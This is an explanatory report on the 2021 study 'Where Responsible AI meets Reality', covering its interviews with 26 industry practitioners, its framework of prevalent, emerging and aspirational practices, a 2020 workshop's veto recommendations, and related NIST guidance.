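# "Where Responsible AI meets Reality": the 2021 interview study of responsible-AI practitioners by Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury

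## Why the study was made and how it was done, 2019 to 2021

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), by Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang, Henriette Cramer and Rumman Chowdhury, is a study of people in industry who were trying to put ethical principles for artificial intelligence into practice. In late 2019 the four researchers interviewed 26 people in 19 organizations. Responsible AI is the work inside organizations to find, prevent and take responsibility for harms from AI systems, such as a hiring tool that ranks one ethnic group below another. In this report, a practitioner is anyone in industry who does this work, officially or as a volunteer.

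The authors knew the field from their own work. Yang worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies. Chowdhury worked at the consulting firm Accenture, and Rakova gave both organizations as her affiliations. Cramer worked at the music-streaming company Spotify, where she had already helped design a checklist for algorithmic bias.

### What researchers knew by 2019

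By 2019, many organizations had published ethical principles for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, their 2019 review of ethics guidelines from around the world, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted 84 documents, 88% of them issued after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, and avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each in more than half. The documents agreed less on the details. Those that endorsed transparency differed on whether developers should disclose the source code, the use of data, the system's limitations or the money invested. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Two of the three organizations that employed Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury had written guidelines included in the review. The Partnership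 on AI had published its tenets, and Accenture's UK branch an ethical framework.

Far fewer researchers had looked at what companies did with such documents. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten major companies for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the themes from the interviews were. Teams often learned of unfair behavior in their products from customer complaints or bad press. Most interviewees said their organizations generally did not reward them for working on fairness. In the survey, only 21% said their team gave fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority, and 36% answered "not at all".

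For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people, most of whom had some formal responsibility for ethics at large companies with a base in California. These "ethics owners" tried to turn outside criticism into company routine. Metcalf and colleagues argued that three habits of thought in the industry limited what ethics owners could do: trust in the judgment of talented engineers, trust that a technical fix exists, and the assumption that the market decides what is possible. A checklist that doesn't change those habits may only make a company feel that it has finished with ethics.

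A few months after the 26 interviews, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) reported on work with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Fairness efforts there depended on individual enthusiasts, who faced social penalties for slowing colleagues down and feared for their careers. One said that raising an issue meant being "this annoying squeaky wheel". Participants thought a checklist could help, provided that leaders changed the culture around it.

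Holstein and colleagues encountered organizational issues while asking what tools teams needed, and Madaio and colleagues did so while designing a checklist. Rakova and colleagues studied these issues from the start. They asked which structures, processes and incentives, which they called enablers, make responsible AI work easier or more effective. They also talked to lawyers, policy staff, salespeople and human resources specialists, whereas Holstein and colleagues had kept to product teams.

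The researchers compared responsible AI work with older campaigns inside companies for legal compliance, diversity and privacy. In their account, companies in each case published principles, then created dedicated jobs, and then faced doubts about whether anything but appearances had changed. They also drew a lesson from Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's research on corporate privacy, that vague rules can strengthen the specialists inside a company because managers then have to rely on their judgment.

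### Ideas borrowed from organization research

Rakova and colleagues used the term "tempered radical", from the Stanford organizational researcher Debra Meyerson, for a practitioner who wants to change an employer without leaving. In *The Tempered Radicals*, Meyerson (2004) described employees who push their companies toward social responsibility by small, persistent steps while fitting in well enough to keep their jobs. She had interviewed 182 people in three companies and dozens of other professionals. One of her examples, Barbara Waugh of Hewlett-Packard, had spent eight months planning a conference on environmental sustainability when the company cancelled all conferences to control expenses. Some of the speakers came from important customers, so Waugh renamed the event a "customer visit", and 150 people attended in September 1998. Meyerson also wrote that small steps are not enough for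 a large shift in policy or resources, which takes people acting together.

How much room such a person has to act depends on the organization, and here Rakova and her colleagues drew on Wanda Orlikowski, who adapted a theory by the sociologist Anthony Giddens in *The Duality of Technology* (1991). In this theory, structures are the rules and resources that people use in their everyday dealings. They enable some actions and constrain others. They are also the result of earlier actions, and people reaffirm them by using them. Orlikowski mentions ways of evaluating an employee as one practice that becomes fixed through habit. If a company's annual review counts only revenue and product launches, for example, an engineer who spends a month testing for bias will do worse in that review. But the review exists only because managers keep applying it, and they could apply a different one.

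"Where Responsible AI meets Reality" takes its view of organizations as "open" from the sociologist Richard Scott. Theorists had earlier thought of organizations as machines for a given task (the "rational" view) or as organisms struggling to survive in their surroundings (the "natural" view). In the 1960s, according to Scott and Davis (2015), theorists began to emphasize how much organizations depend on the wider environment and how far it penetrates them. On this view, regulators, journalists and customers are part of how a company works, and the company's boundary is hard to draw.

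Theorists of the natural view emphasize that the goals an organization professes often differ from the goals that govern what its members do, according to the definitions reproduced in the blog post *Organizations as open systems* (2019). Rakova and colleagues leave this out, though it would have suited their study because it is a fairly good description of a company that has AI principles on its website but nobody in charge of them.

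Rakova and her colleagues use this theory to describe what they heard. They do not test it, and it is hard to think of an interview that would have counted against it.

### The interviews and the analysis

Rakova and colleagues recruited by snowball sampling, starting with people within reach, who then recommended others. Candidates had to work closely with product, policy or legal teams. The results of their work had to directly affect machine-learning products or services, and some of the work had to concern responsible AI. The researchers excluded people in purely research roles.

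Six of the 26 interviewees worked in product management, four each in engineering and policy, three each in legal departments and machine-learning research, and two each in AI strategy, human resources, and marketing and sales. Ten had a background in social science and eight in computer science. On average they had spent five years and five months with their organization, but two people with decades of service raised that average, and only nine had been there for more than five years. The interviewees were spread across four continents, but 21 were in the United States, with two in the United Kingdom and one each in Australia, Denmark and Japan.

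Two interviews took half an hour and the rest 60 to 90 minutes. They were semi-structured, meaning that everyone got the same standard questions and the interviewers could follow up on whatever seemed interesting. An industrial-organizational psychologist and practitioners at three organizations had reviewed the script, which the authors print as an appendix. It covers:

- the person's role, how it had changed, and whether the formal title matched the actual work;
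- how the responsible AI effort began, who sponsored it, and whether people were volunteering their time;
- who was accountable for identifying risks, finding remedies and fixing mistakes, and who inside the organization supported the effort or didn't;
- how the company judged and rewarded performance;
- "risk culture", including relations with the legal and communications departments and the ethical tensions the team faced;
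- the "future dream state", with follow-ups on what the organization would have to change, retire or keep to get there.

Interviewers asked participants what their company's pay and appraisal system was meant to encourage, and then what it actually encouraged. They also asked each person to rate the company's tolerance for risk from 1 to 5, but the published results don't include those ratings.

Interviewees could decline to be recorded, and only 11 interviews were recorded. For the other 15, the researchers took notes on the answers during the conversation. Several interviewees asked to check the notes before the researchers used them, to make sure nothing revealed their identity.

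The researchers analyzed the interviews using two techniques from contextual design, a method for basing products on close study of the people who use them. The first is the interpretation session. Beyer and Holtzblatt explain in *Contextual Design* that a team of people from different specialties goes through the whole story of an interview together and captures the issues that come up. Each point becomes a short note. The team then builds an affinity diagram, which O'Reilly's *Building an Affinity Diagram*, a chapter from a handbook on the method, describes as a wall-sized hierarchy of the notes from all the interviews. Team members put notes that seem to belong together side by side, without choosing categories beforehand. The university slides *Affinity diagrams* (2019) recommend groups of four to six notes. The team labels each group, then sorts the labels into broader groups in the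 same way until it has a handful of themes.

Rakova and colleagues report that they coded what interviewees had said, grouped the codes into progressively broader themes, and studied how the themes were related. They arrived at four questions that every organization has to answer, each with a prevalent, an emerging and an aspirational form.

This kind of sorting takes a good deal of judgment. One interviewee recalled that new concerns kept prompting the question "Whose job is this?" The authors place the remark under their question about when organizations act, but it would fit equally well under their question about internal structures, where they discuss unclear roles.

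Rakova posted the first preprint of *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* on 22 June 2020 and the last of three revisions on 3 March 2021. The four authors also wrote a short article for managers, *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice* (2020), in the MIT Sloan Management Review, and Rakova (2021) presented the research on the Partnership on AI's website on 8 March 2021. The final version of the paper came out in April 2021, well over a year after the interviews. It appeared in an issue of the proceedings of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) on computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people work together through technology.

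### What the design can and cannot support

A random sample was probably impossible in 2019, since nobody had a list of practitioners to draw from. Access was difficult too. Holstein and colleagues met people who feared their company's name would reach the press, distrusted researchers, or worried about giving away trade secrets, and many declined to take part. To address this, Rakova and colleagues talked to practitioners before and after the interviews, protected their anonymity and let them refuse to be recorded. They believe a shared understanding of the work made people more open, which is plausible given where the researchers were employed. Some interviewees spoke of stress and of colleagues who would not accept scrutiny, and they would probably have disclosed less in a questionnaire from a stranger.

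This way of recruiting produced a self-selected sample. People who recommend one another may well share a vocabulary and a set of complaints. Organizations with no responsible AI effort are missing, which probably makes the field look more active than it was. Executives who turned such work down are also missing, or at least do not appear in that capacity, so the accounts of resistance come from people who faced it. "Where Responsible AI meets Reality" does not name the 19 organizations, so outsiders cannot tell whether their own employers are among them.

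Holstein and colleagues, who also used snowball sampling, admitted that they might have found unusually motivated people, and suggested reading their results as barriers that stop even the motivated. The results of this study can be read the same way, though Rakova and colleagues do not suggest it. Their paper has no limitations section, and it mentions neither an ethics review nor any check on whether different analysts would have coded the interviews alike.

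A bigger problem, to my mind's eye of any careful reader, is the missing numbers.

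## What the practitioners reported: four questions and three stages

Rakova and colleagues give exact numbers only for their interviewees' circumstances. Of the 26, 14 worked alone on responsible AI. Eleven did the work voluntarily, outside their official duties, and 15 had official roles. Eight of those 15 were external hires. The other seven had moved from different jobs in the same organization, four from project management, two from research and one from a legal department. Seven of the 26 had started their responsible AI work at their current employer within the past year.

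At least three people with official roles worked alone, since 14 people in the sample did so and only 11 were volunteers. Most people with official roles, however, said they benefited from being free to shape the job themselves.

A few interviewees described work-related stress. The researchers also heard some voices change when the conversation turned to ethical tensions, accountability or the company's attitude to risk. Some interviewees had left their organizations by October 2020, when the researchers submitted the paper. The researchers did not report how many left or why, so the departures are weak evidence that the work drove people out.

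"Where Responsible AI meets Reality" uses only words such as "most", "many" and "a few" to indicate how many people said something about their companies. "The majority" means at least 14 people, but "a few" could mean three or seven, which is a big difference in a sample of 26.

### The table

Rakova and colleagues distinguish three stages under each of their four questions. Prevalent practices are the ones they heard about most often. Emerging practices are ones that several people described, though fewer than described the prevalent ones. The aspirational future is what people described when the interviewers asked about the ideal state of their work.

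| Question | Prevalent | Emerging | Aspirational |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and how do we act? | Reactive: nothing happens without outside pressure, for example from the media or regulators | Proactive: organizations address possible problems on their own initiative | Anticipatory: organizations have frameworks in place for foreseeing risks |
| How do we measure success? | Performance trade-offs: poorly informed talk about trade-offs with performance dominates discussion of responsible AI | Provenance: organizations have metrics and processes for evaluating responsible AI projects | Concrete results: organizations count effects on society as results and track them with data |
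| What are the internal structures we rely on? | Lack of accountability: the work falls through the cracks because nobody is sure whose role it is | Structural support: organizations begin to build support for the work on top of their existing structures | Integrated: the work is part of every business process that involves product teams |
| How do we resolve tensions? | Fragmented: the incentives of individuals and teams do not match the organization's mission statement | Rigid: inflexible incentives discourage people from addressing ethical tensions | Aligned: people resolve ethical tensions according to the organization's mission and values |

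"Emerging" is a slightly misleading name, because the researchers sorted practices by how often they came up, not by age. A rarely mentioned practice may be new and spreading, or years old and confined to a few unusual companies.

### When and how to act

In most accounts, companies acted because of bad press or the fear of it, though legal compliance could also prompt them to act. Many interviewees said colleagues could treat responsible AI as a "taboo topic", and some got around this by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about …?" ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, had reported in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) that software used across the United States to predict future criminals was biased against Black people. The software's maker, Northpointe, disputed the analysis but would not share its own calculations, according to Privacy International's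 *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

The ProPublica question helps a manager picture clearly how inaction might hurt the company. It probably works less well for harms that reporters are unlikely to find.

Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. The volunteers' work gave these companies evidence that they needed a team. Rakova and colleagues write that the volunteers went far beyond their job descriptions and sometimes risked their careers.

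A few organizations had become proactive. They routinely reviewed machine-learning systems, often with several teams sharing the work and the legal department supervising. Some also trained new employees in responsible AI or wrote educational material for customers. But even in these organizations, the work depended mostly on individual initiative. One interviewee took screenshots of an algorithm's problematic results and shared them with influential colleagues to win support.

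In the interviews, the "anticipatory" approach differs from the "proactive" one mostly in who does the organizing, which is hard to see from the table. Under the anticipatory approach that many interviewees hoped for, nobody would have to campaign for a review. Technical tools would check each team's models and feed the results into a company-wide evaluation before launch. Customers would also make their own assessments and report risks back, and one practitioner questioned whether to work at all with customers who refused. Customers' assessments matter because a business customer may use a model in a setting its developers never see, and 24 of the 26 interviewees worked for organizations that sold to other businesses, sometimes alongside consumers.

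This vision contains some tension, because interviewees wanted tools to evaluate models on a large scale, but several also said that predefined quantitative metrics cannot settle responsible AI issues.

### How to measure success

Employers most commonly judged the interviewees on work that generated revenue. Product teams tracked clicks, time spent using the product, new users and churn (the rate at which customers leave). Removing a bias from a model may not change any of these numbers, and if it prevents a scandal, the team has no event to measure.

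Most interviewees called the lack of suitable metrics one of their biggest challenges. Without metrics, they had trouble showing what they had achieved, which made it harder to get credit or pay for it. One said many volunteers couldn't work out how to present their efforts in a performance evaluation. Some practitioners made a financial case for their work, arguing that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards.

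Interviewees named other obstacles. Short development cycles favored whatever was quick to measure. Engineering teams often lacked the skills for qualitative research, such as talking to the people a product affects, and gave it low priority. Some leaders expected "magic", meaning an easy solution that might not exist. Product managers tried to use metrics from academic research, but these differed from the ones their companies tracked. Privacy restrictions could prevent academics from publishing work based on company data, which gave them less reason to study a company's actual problems.

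Some interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. The paper gives no example, but US employment law has a good one. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. However, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small.

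Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how computer scientists reduced this rule to a formula, named it "disparate impact" after a body of discrimination law, and built it into popular fairness software. In court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and judges give more weight to significance tests. The formula also gives different answers for acceptances and rejections. If a model passes 98% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.82, above the threshold, but the model rejects women ten times as often as men. Seeing 0.82 may lead a team to stop looking, when without any metric it would at least know that it had measured nothing.

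The table's entry for prevalent practices does not quite match this evidence. "Ill-informed performance trade-offs" presumably refers to the belief that a fairer model has to be less accurate or less profitable, but nearly all the findings that Rakova and colleagues present under this question are about missing or unsuitable metrics. They also never explain why they call the emerging stage "provenance".

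At that stage, a few organizations had metrics and processes for evaluating the risks of their products. Interviewees were enthusiastic about moving beyond ethics washing, in which organizations publish ethical commitments for appearance without changing their practices. These employers rewarded internal education and risk-taking for the public good, investigated possible problems, and made it easier for departments to work together.

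In the aspirational future, every product team's performance indicators would include responsible AI, and employee evaluations would credit qualitative work. Practitioners would work more closely with marginalized communities. Outside experts would help set benchmarks before a product is released and would keep monitoring it afterwards.

### Internal structures

Interviewees most often described uncertainty about who was responsible for what. Where responsibility is unclear, whether a problem gets attention depends on the rank of the employee who notices it. Several interviewees said their own seniority got colleagues to listen to their concerns. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team said "I saw ethical concerns", but described difficult communication between the managers and the team and said "People weren't open for scrutinization."

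Where emerging practices existed, teams working at every stage of a product's life shared accountability. Shared accountability can easily leave nobody feeling responsible, and some of the other structures interviewees listed help prevent this. They mentioned processes for holding teams to their commitments, a route for taking problems to management, internal review boards, and rules on publication and release that people followed. Some companies had also placed responsible AI specialists inside product groups.

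Interviewees counted the freedom to shape one's own role among these helpful structures, even though vague roles are the main complaint under prevalent practices. A loose job description probably helps people who already have a mandate but gives volunteers no formal basis for their work.

Most interviewees imagined a future in which new features could not be released without a responsible AI review and report. This was one of the most specific wishes in the study and one of the few that a majority shared. Some wanted new operations staff to keep assessing systems after release, which machine-learning engineers were doing at the time. Others wanted outsiders to examine the company's work. They imagined that public shaming over serious failures would push companies to build shared benchmarks and learn from one another's mistakes.

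### Resolving tensions, and why the table is not a ladder

Most interviewees saw a mismatch between their company's mission statement and the incentives of its teams and employees. They settled conflicts case by case, according to their own values, and relied on people they knew for information or support. One interviewee's team built prototypes for particular regions and had to keep telling colleagues not to use them more widely. Colleagues also described models as complete while the team was still validating them.

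The emerging practice is at least a partial improvement under the other three questions. Here it is "rigid" incentives, and Rakova and colleagues write that moving to them takes an organization away from the aspirational future. The company has moved decisions from individuals to formal processes, which is progress elsewhere in the study, but these processes reward the wrong things. Interviewees reported that companies rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them, and that research and product teams struggled to justify responsible AI projects against priorities that fitted the existing metrics better. Inertia then kept the incentives in place.

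A company with fragmented incentives may therefore be easier to reform than one with rigid incentives. An employee there can sometimes get a problem fixed by talking to the right person, whereas in the rigid company that person has targets to meet and a formal reason to refuse. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity* (2021), lead author Rakova repeated for a wider audience that not all emerging practices lead to the future the interviewees wanted. The paper also warns against reading the stages as a straight line from one fixed state to another.

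Rigid incentives may not belong in the emerging column. Rakova and colleagues reserve that column for things that fewer people described, but they introduce rigid incentives as "one of the biggest challenges" that practitioners reported. They also list dependence on trusted personal contacts as an obstacle at this stage, though they found nearly the same thing under prevalent practices.

For the aspirational future, several interviewees wanted leaders to make responsible AI part of the organization's mission and turn it into goals for each employee. Everyone would understand risk, and a solution from one department would spread quickly to the rest. Leaders would admit failures in public. All of this assumes a good mission, because if a company's real mission is growth, resolving tensions in line with it will not help the people its products harm.

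### The burden on individuals

The paper's main argument, which draws on all four questions, is that prevalent practices put the burden of responsible AI on individuals. Someone who wants to raise a problem has to do the responsible AI work on top of their own job, unless it is already part of that job. They also have to design new company procedures and persuade colleagues to adopt them. Few engineers have any training in redesigning an organization, which is a profession in itself.

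The problems also reinforce one another. Without metrics, a volunteer can't show results, and without results it is hard to argue for a paid position. The work then stays with volunteers, who have little time to develop metrics. Emerging practices mostly help by relieving people of some of the organizing, which leaves them more time for the models. In the aspirational future, companies would employ full-time staff with the skills to change the organization, and everyone else could concentrate on their own part of the work.

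The argument fits the 11 volunteers best. The 15 people with official roles had paid time for responsible AI, though many probably still had to do the persuading.

### An invented example

Suppose a company is two weeks from launching a model that screens job applications, and an engineer who volunteers for responsible AI work finds in a test that the model passes 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B.

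The ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, which is below four-fifths. How much this means depends on the number of applicants. With 50 from each group, 30 and 21 passed, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. With 500 from each group, chance would almost never produce the same ratio.

The legal status of the four-fifths rule is uncertain, though the engineer's finding would be worth investigating under any law. The Justice Department concluded on June 9, 2026 that the guidelines containing the rule are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed its references to them. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

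Under prevalent practices, the engineer has no obvious person to tell. The product manager's targets are the launch date and the number of customers, and the legal department has never seen a result like this. The engineer repeats the test in the evenings, asks what would happen if a journalist got hold of the result, and finally reaches a vice president through a friend. The launch date may or may not change. The engineer's next performance review includes the delay to their own project but not the test.

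Now suppose the company has the emerging practices, including the rigid incentives. The engineer sends the result to a review board, which tells the product team to fix the problem. The team's bonus still depends on launching on time, so it adjusts the model until 48% of group B passes. The ratio is now exactly 0.80, and the board approves the launch in writing. Nobody has asked why the model rejected so many people from group B, and it may still be unfair. With 500 applicants from each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tests.

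In the aspirational future, the product team would have compared pass rates months earlier because its performance indicators included them, and the test would not depend on a volunteer. The team would have had time to find the cause, such as the model giving lower scores to people with gaps in employment. A report would be required before release, and customers would send back results from real applicants.

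Two difficulties would remain even then. Interviewees reported that companies often lack data on sensitive attributes, and nobody could have calculated the 60% and the 42% without knowing who belongs to which group. Someone would also have to decide whether employment gaps predict job performance and what size of difference is acceptable. The framework covers who should deal with such questions and when, but does not answer them.

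### How far the framework holds

The aspirational column lists what interviewees described when asked for a "future dream state." The study does not show that any organization had reached this state, or that reaching it would make products less harmful. Much of the column reverses complaints in the prevalent column; for example, unclear roles become integrated ones. The interviewees would also gain status, staff and budget if their employers made these changes. That doesn't make them wrong, but an executive who had to pay for the changes might have described a different ideal.

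The emerging column is better supported because interviewees were describing things that existed. But the evidence that a review board or a training course helped is still only that practitioners believed it did. Rakova and colleagues also do not compare the 19 organizations, so it is unclear whether a company that is proactive about reviews also tends to have better metrics, or whether the four questions are largely unrelated.

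The wish for compulsory reviews before release would be the easiest to test. A researcher could compare reviewed products with similar unreviewed ones and count the problems found afterwards. The paper contains no such comparison, and if the interviewees were right about the state of their metrics, few companies in 2019 could have supplied the data for one.

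## The 2020 workshop, its recommendations and AI governance

After the interviews, the researchers took their early findings to FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing held in Barcelona from 27 to 30 January 2020. They asked people in the field what a company could do about the problems they had found. *Assessing the intersection of organizational structure and FAT\*, efforts within industry* (Rakova, Chowdhury and Yang, 2020) announced a tutorial there that would present the interviews and then split participants into small groups.

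"Where Responsible AI meets Reality" describes the event only as a workshop at "a machine learning conference", and still has the placeholder "anonymized for review" where the name should be. The tutorial is almost certainly that workshop, since the format matches and the tutorial's website, *How we organize shapes the work that we do*, uses the same model of change that Rakova later described as the basis of the workshop.

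### The exercise

The first half of the workshop was a presentation of the literature and the preliminary findings. Participants then formed 13 groups of four to six, so between 52 and 78 people took part. They came from industry, universities, government and civil society. Each group received a description of an imaginary AI company with the prevalent practices and discussed it at a whiteboard. The facilitators asked about:

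- emerging practices that might exist in such a company;
- structures that had nothing to do with responsible AI but protected those practices anyway;
- outliers, meaning practices unlike anything else in the scenario;
- connections between all of these, and which ones would reinforce themselves if someone strengthened them.

The questions are based on the Berkana Institute's "Two Loops" model. According to Simon Fraser University's *Two Loop Model*, the upper loop represents an existing system, which rises, peaks and declines. Stewards try to keep it healthy for as long as possible. As it declines, other people give it "hospice care" so that it ends with little damage and others can learn from it. The lower loop represents a new system that grows out of the old one's decline.

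Wheatley and Frieze (2006), in *Using Emergence to Take Social Innovation to Scale*, describe how the new system grows. Scattered people first form networks. Some networks become communities of practice, whose members deliberately develop the work together, and these communities can become an influential system. Corrigan, who has written about using the model, lists the four original steps along the lower loop as name, connect, nourish and illuminate. In a company, this could mean identifying the volunteers who test models on their own initiative, introducing them to one another, giving them time and money, and publicizing their results.

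The lower loop fits the companies in the interviews where volunteers' investigations led to a full-time team. The upper loop fits less well, because the interviews give no sign that product development driven by revenue targets was in decline. Wheatley and Frieze also think emergence achieves more than "planned, incremental change", while Meyerson's tempered radicals advance by small steps. The paper does not mention the Two Loops model, so it does not address this difference.

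### What the groups recommended

Rakova and colleagues report four results.

The first is a veto. Several groups said that before asking how to make an AI system fair, a company should ask whether to build it at all, since the system may be too dangerous or the problem may not need AI. If the answer is no, work must stop. The groups wanted to give this power to individual employees through whistleblower protections, to internal committees drawn from several disciplines, and to outside investors and board members. According to the paper, the most important feature is that nobody can overrule a decision to stop.

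The second is to combine internal and external pressure. People inside a company can see more of its data and examine a product before release, while people outside can build coalitions and don't have to fear for their jobs. The paper's literature review has an example of each. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested commercial facial-analysis systems from outside and prompted some companies to respond. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues developed a procedure for internal audits at Google.

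The third is to create channels of communication between employees and leaders, leaders and the board, and the company and the people its products affect. One group suggested a regular town hall, partly open to the public, where employees could help shape the organization's values.

The fourth is a warning that these measures depend on one another. Employees will not speak frankly at a town hall, for example, unless they are protected from retaliation. This is plausible, but it makes the other recommendations harder to test. If a company holds town halls and nothing improves, a supporter can always blame the lack of a whistleblower policy.

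The workshop results are weaker evidence than the interviews. The participants were different people, whom the researchers call "highly self-selected", and they were designing a solution for an imaginary company. They had also just heard the interview findings, so their agreement with the interviewees about outside scrutiny, for example, isn't independent confirmation. Rakova and colleagues don't report how they analyzed the groups' work or how many groups supported each idea, so "multiple groups" could mean two of the 13.

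The researchers offered the four themes as a starting point for experiments and hoped that organizations would pool their results. They had originally planned something larger. According to the tutorial's abstract, facilitators and participants would turn the discussion into scenarios and guidelines for a follow-up report. The paper covers the workshop's results in about a page.

On the tutorial's website, the organizers had pointed to aviation, where the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents with a "go-team" of eight to 12 experts, and manufacturers and government use what the team learns. The four recommendations do not include this idea, though it would have suited the workshop's second theme because such a team combines an outsider's independence with access to inside information.

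### How a veto would work

The paper does not explain exactly who would hold the veto, what evidence they would need, or how work could resume once a team had fixed the problem. The three groups of proposed holders differ greatly. Whistleblower protection lets an employee report a problem without punishment, but it does not itself stop a project. Investors could stop a project by threatening to withdraw their money, but they rarely know what a product team is building.

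The question of evidence matters most. In the earlier hiring example, a test with only 50 applicants from each group could not rule out chance. That is a good reason to test more applicants, but probably not to let one person end the project for good.

Giving more people a veto catches more harmful systems but also blocks more sound ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is developing 100 systems, 10 harmful and 90 sound. Each veto holder independently misses a harmful system half the time and wrongly blocks a sound one 5% of the time.

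| Who can stop a system | Harmful systems released (of 10) | Sound systems stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5.0 (50%) | 4.5 (5%) |
| Any one of five holders | 0.3 (3%) | 20.4 (23%) |
| Any two of five holders together | 1.9 (19%) | 2.0 (2%) |

With five holders, a harmful system gets through only if all five miss it, which has a 0.5⁵ chance, or about 3%. A sound system gets through only if none of the five blocks it, which has a 0.95⁵ chance, or about 77%, so they block about 23% of sound systems. Compared with a single holder, five holders prevent nearly five more harmful releases but block about 16 more sound systems. That may be well worth it for systems that help decide who goes to prison, but far from worth it for systems that recommend songs.

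Requiring two of the five to agree on a veto does better on both counts than leaving it to a single holder. But an employee acting alone could then no longer use the veto, and the workshop groups specifically wanted lone employees to have that power.

The calculation also depends heavily on the holders making their mistakes independently. If all five read the same test report, they will tend to miss the same problems. If they always make the same mistakes, five holders are no better than one, and half of the harmful systems get through. A company would therefore gain more from a second holder who runs separate tests than from four more who read the first one's results.

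An appeal would save some of the sound AI systems that a veto would block, but the workshop's rule seems to exclude appeals. The paper states that "other considerations" cannot overrule the decision, which could also mean that new safety evidence can reopen the case but a sales target can't. A company would need to settle which reading applies before giving anyone a veto, because people may hesitate to use one that nobody can undo.

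### Articles for managers and outsiders

Rakova and colleagues also wrote for managers, in an October 2020 article in the MIT Sloan Management Review. Its summary describes people in charge of responsible AI as moving from principles to "system-level change", and reports that "the practice has a long way to go". It also calls the research a "survey", which could lead managers to think the sample was larger and more representative than 26 interviews.

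The March 2021 post on the Partnership on AI's website was for people outside the large technology companies. Rakova repeated the four themes and added a conclusion that is not in the paper, that outsiders who care about responsible AI should "step up in solidarity" with practitioners inside. The post appeared shortly after Google dismissed a leader of its ethical AI team, and Rakova acknowledged that such setbacks could leave outsiders feeling they could only watch. She argued that networks of people with shared beliefs, the lower loop of the Two Loops model, can be alternatives to the dominant structures.

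The post contains little about what solidarity would involve in practice. Outsiders can't give an employee a veto, but they could make speaking up less risky, for instance by paying for a lawyer or offering a job to someone who has lost theirs.

### Guidance from NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and a Playbook of suggestions for applying it. The Playbook has four parts: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The Map part lists "Where Responsible AI meets Reality" as one of six references for its item on human oversight.

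NIST does not explain what it took from the study. The other five references are mostly about people supervising automated decisions, which is not what Rakova and her colleagues studied. The most likely connection is NIST's remark in the same item that oversight will not work "without organizational buy-in and accountability mechanisms". The interviewees would certainly have agreed with that, but many others in the field would have too.

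On whether to build a system at all, NIST cites a different work, *When not to design, build, or deploy*, by Solon Barocas, Asia Biega, Benjamin Fish and colleagues. It comes from the same 2020 conference in Barcelona, where people were evidently already discussing the idea behind the veto.

NIST's *Govern* and *Manage* do not cite the study, but they contain many similar ideas. *Govern* suggests whistleblower protections for insiders who report serious problems, and impact assessments that can help with "go/no-go" decisions. It also suggests managing testing separately from development, and describes testers who report directly to executives. *Manage* recommends a formal decision on whether development or deployment should proceed, and lists circumstances in which a company may need to switch a system off, such as when the risks exceed what the company has decided to tolerate.

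NIST supplies some of what the workshop left out. A company following the Playbook sets a maximum level of risk in advance and compares each system with it. The company can treat risks that are too hard to assess as a reason not to go ahead. NIST's *Measure* also recommends that companies document these decisions and track exceptions to their policies, which would let an auditor see how often managers made exceptions for profitable products.

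But NIST leaves out the feature that mattered most to the workshop groups. Under the Playbook, executives declare how much risk they will accept and take responsibility for the decisions. Nobody below them has a final veto, and nothing prevents them from raising that limit. The closest NIST comes is asking companies whether the person who receives a complaint has the authority to "modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI".

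NIST and the workshop also differ on investors. NIST wants go/no-go decisions to be independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests. Investors have a financial interest, so giving them a veto would be hard to reconcile with that rule. The rule would also weaken the argument about bad press, which many interviewees had found to be their most effective.

Other links are weaker. The ACM's page for the tutorial's abstract lists three works that cite it, including a 2020 paper on IEEE 7010, a standard for assessing how AI affects human well-being. NIST cites that paper, as well as separate work by Yang on documenting machine-learning systems and by Chowdhury on a competition at Twitter to find algorithmic bias. The study's authors may therefore have influenced NIST's guidance more than this one study did. NIST is now revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards,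 so the references may change.

### Review boards, whistleblower law and release reviews

Several other developments resemble the workshop's proposals, though nothing shows that the workshop influenced them.

Algorithm review boards most closely resemble the oversight committees that the groups had in mind. Organizations have set them up particularly in finance and health care, and practitioners interviewed about them counted them among the internal controls they used and preferred most. Hospitals and universities have institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, but the practitioners did not consider these sufficient for governing AI. Algorithm review boards have no standard form, however, and organizations do not measure their results well. Rakova and her colleagues found the same measurement problem in 2019, and it means that nobody can yet put real numbers into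 a table like the one above.

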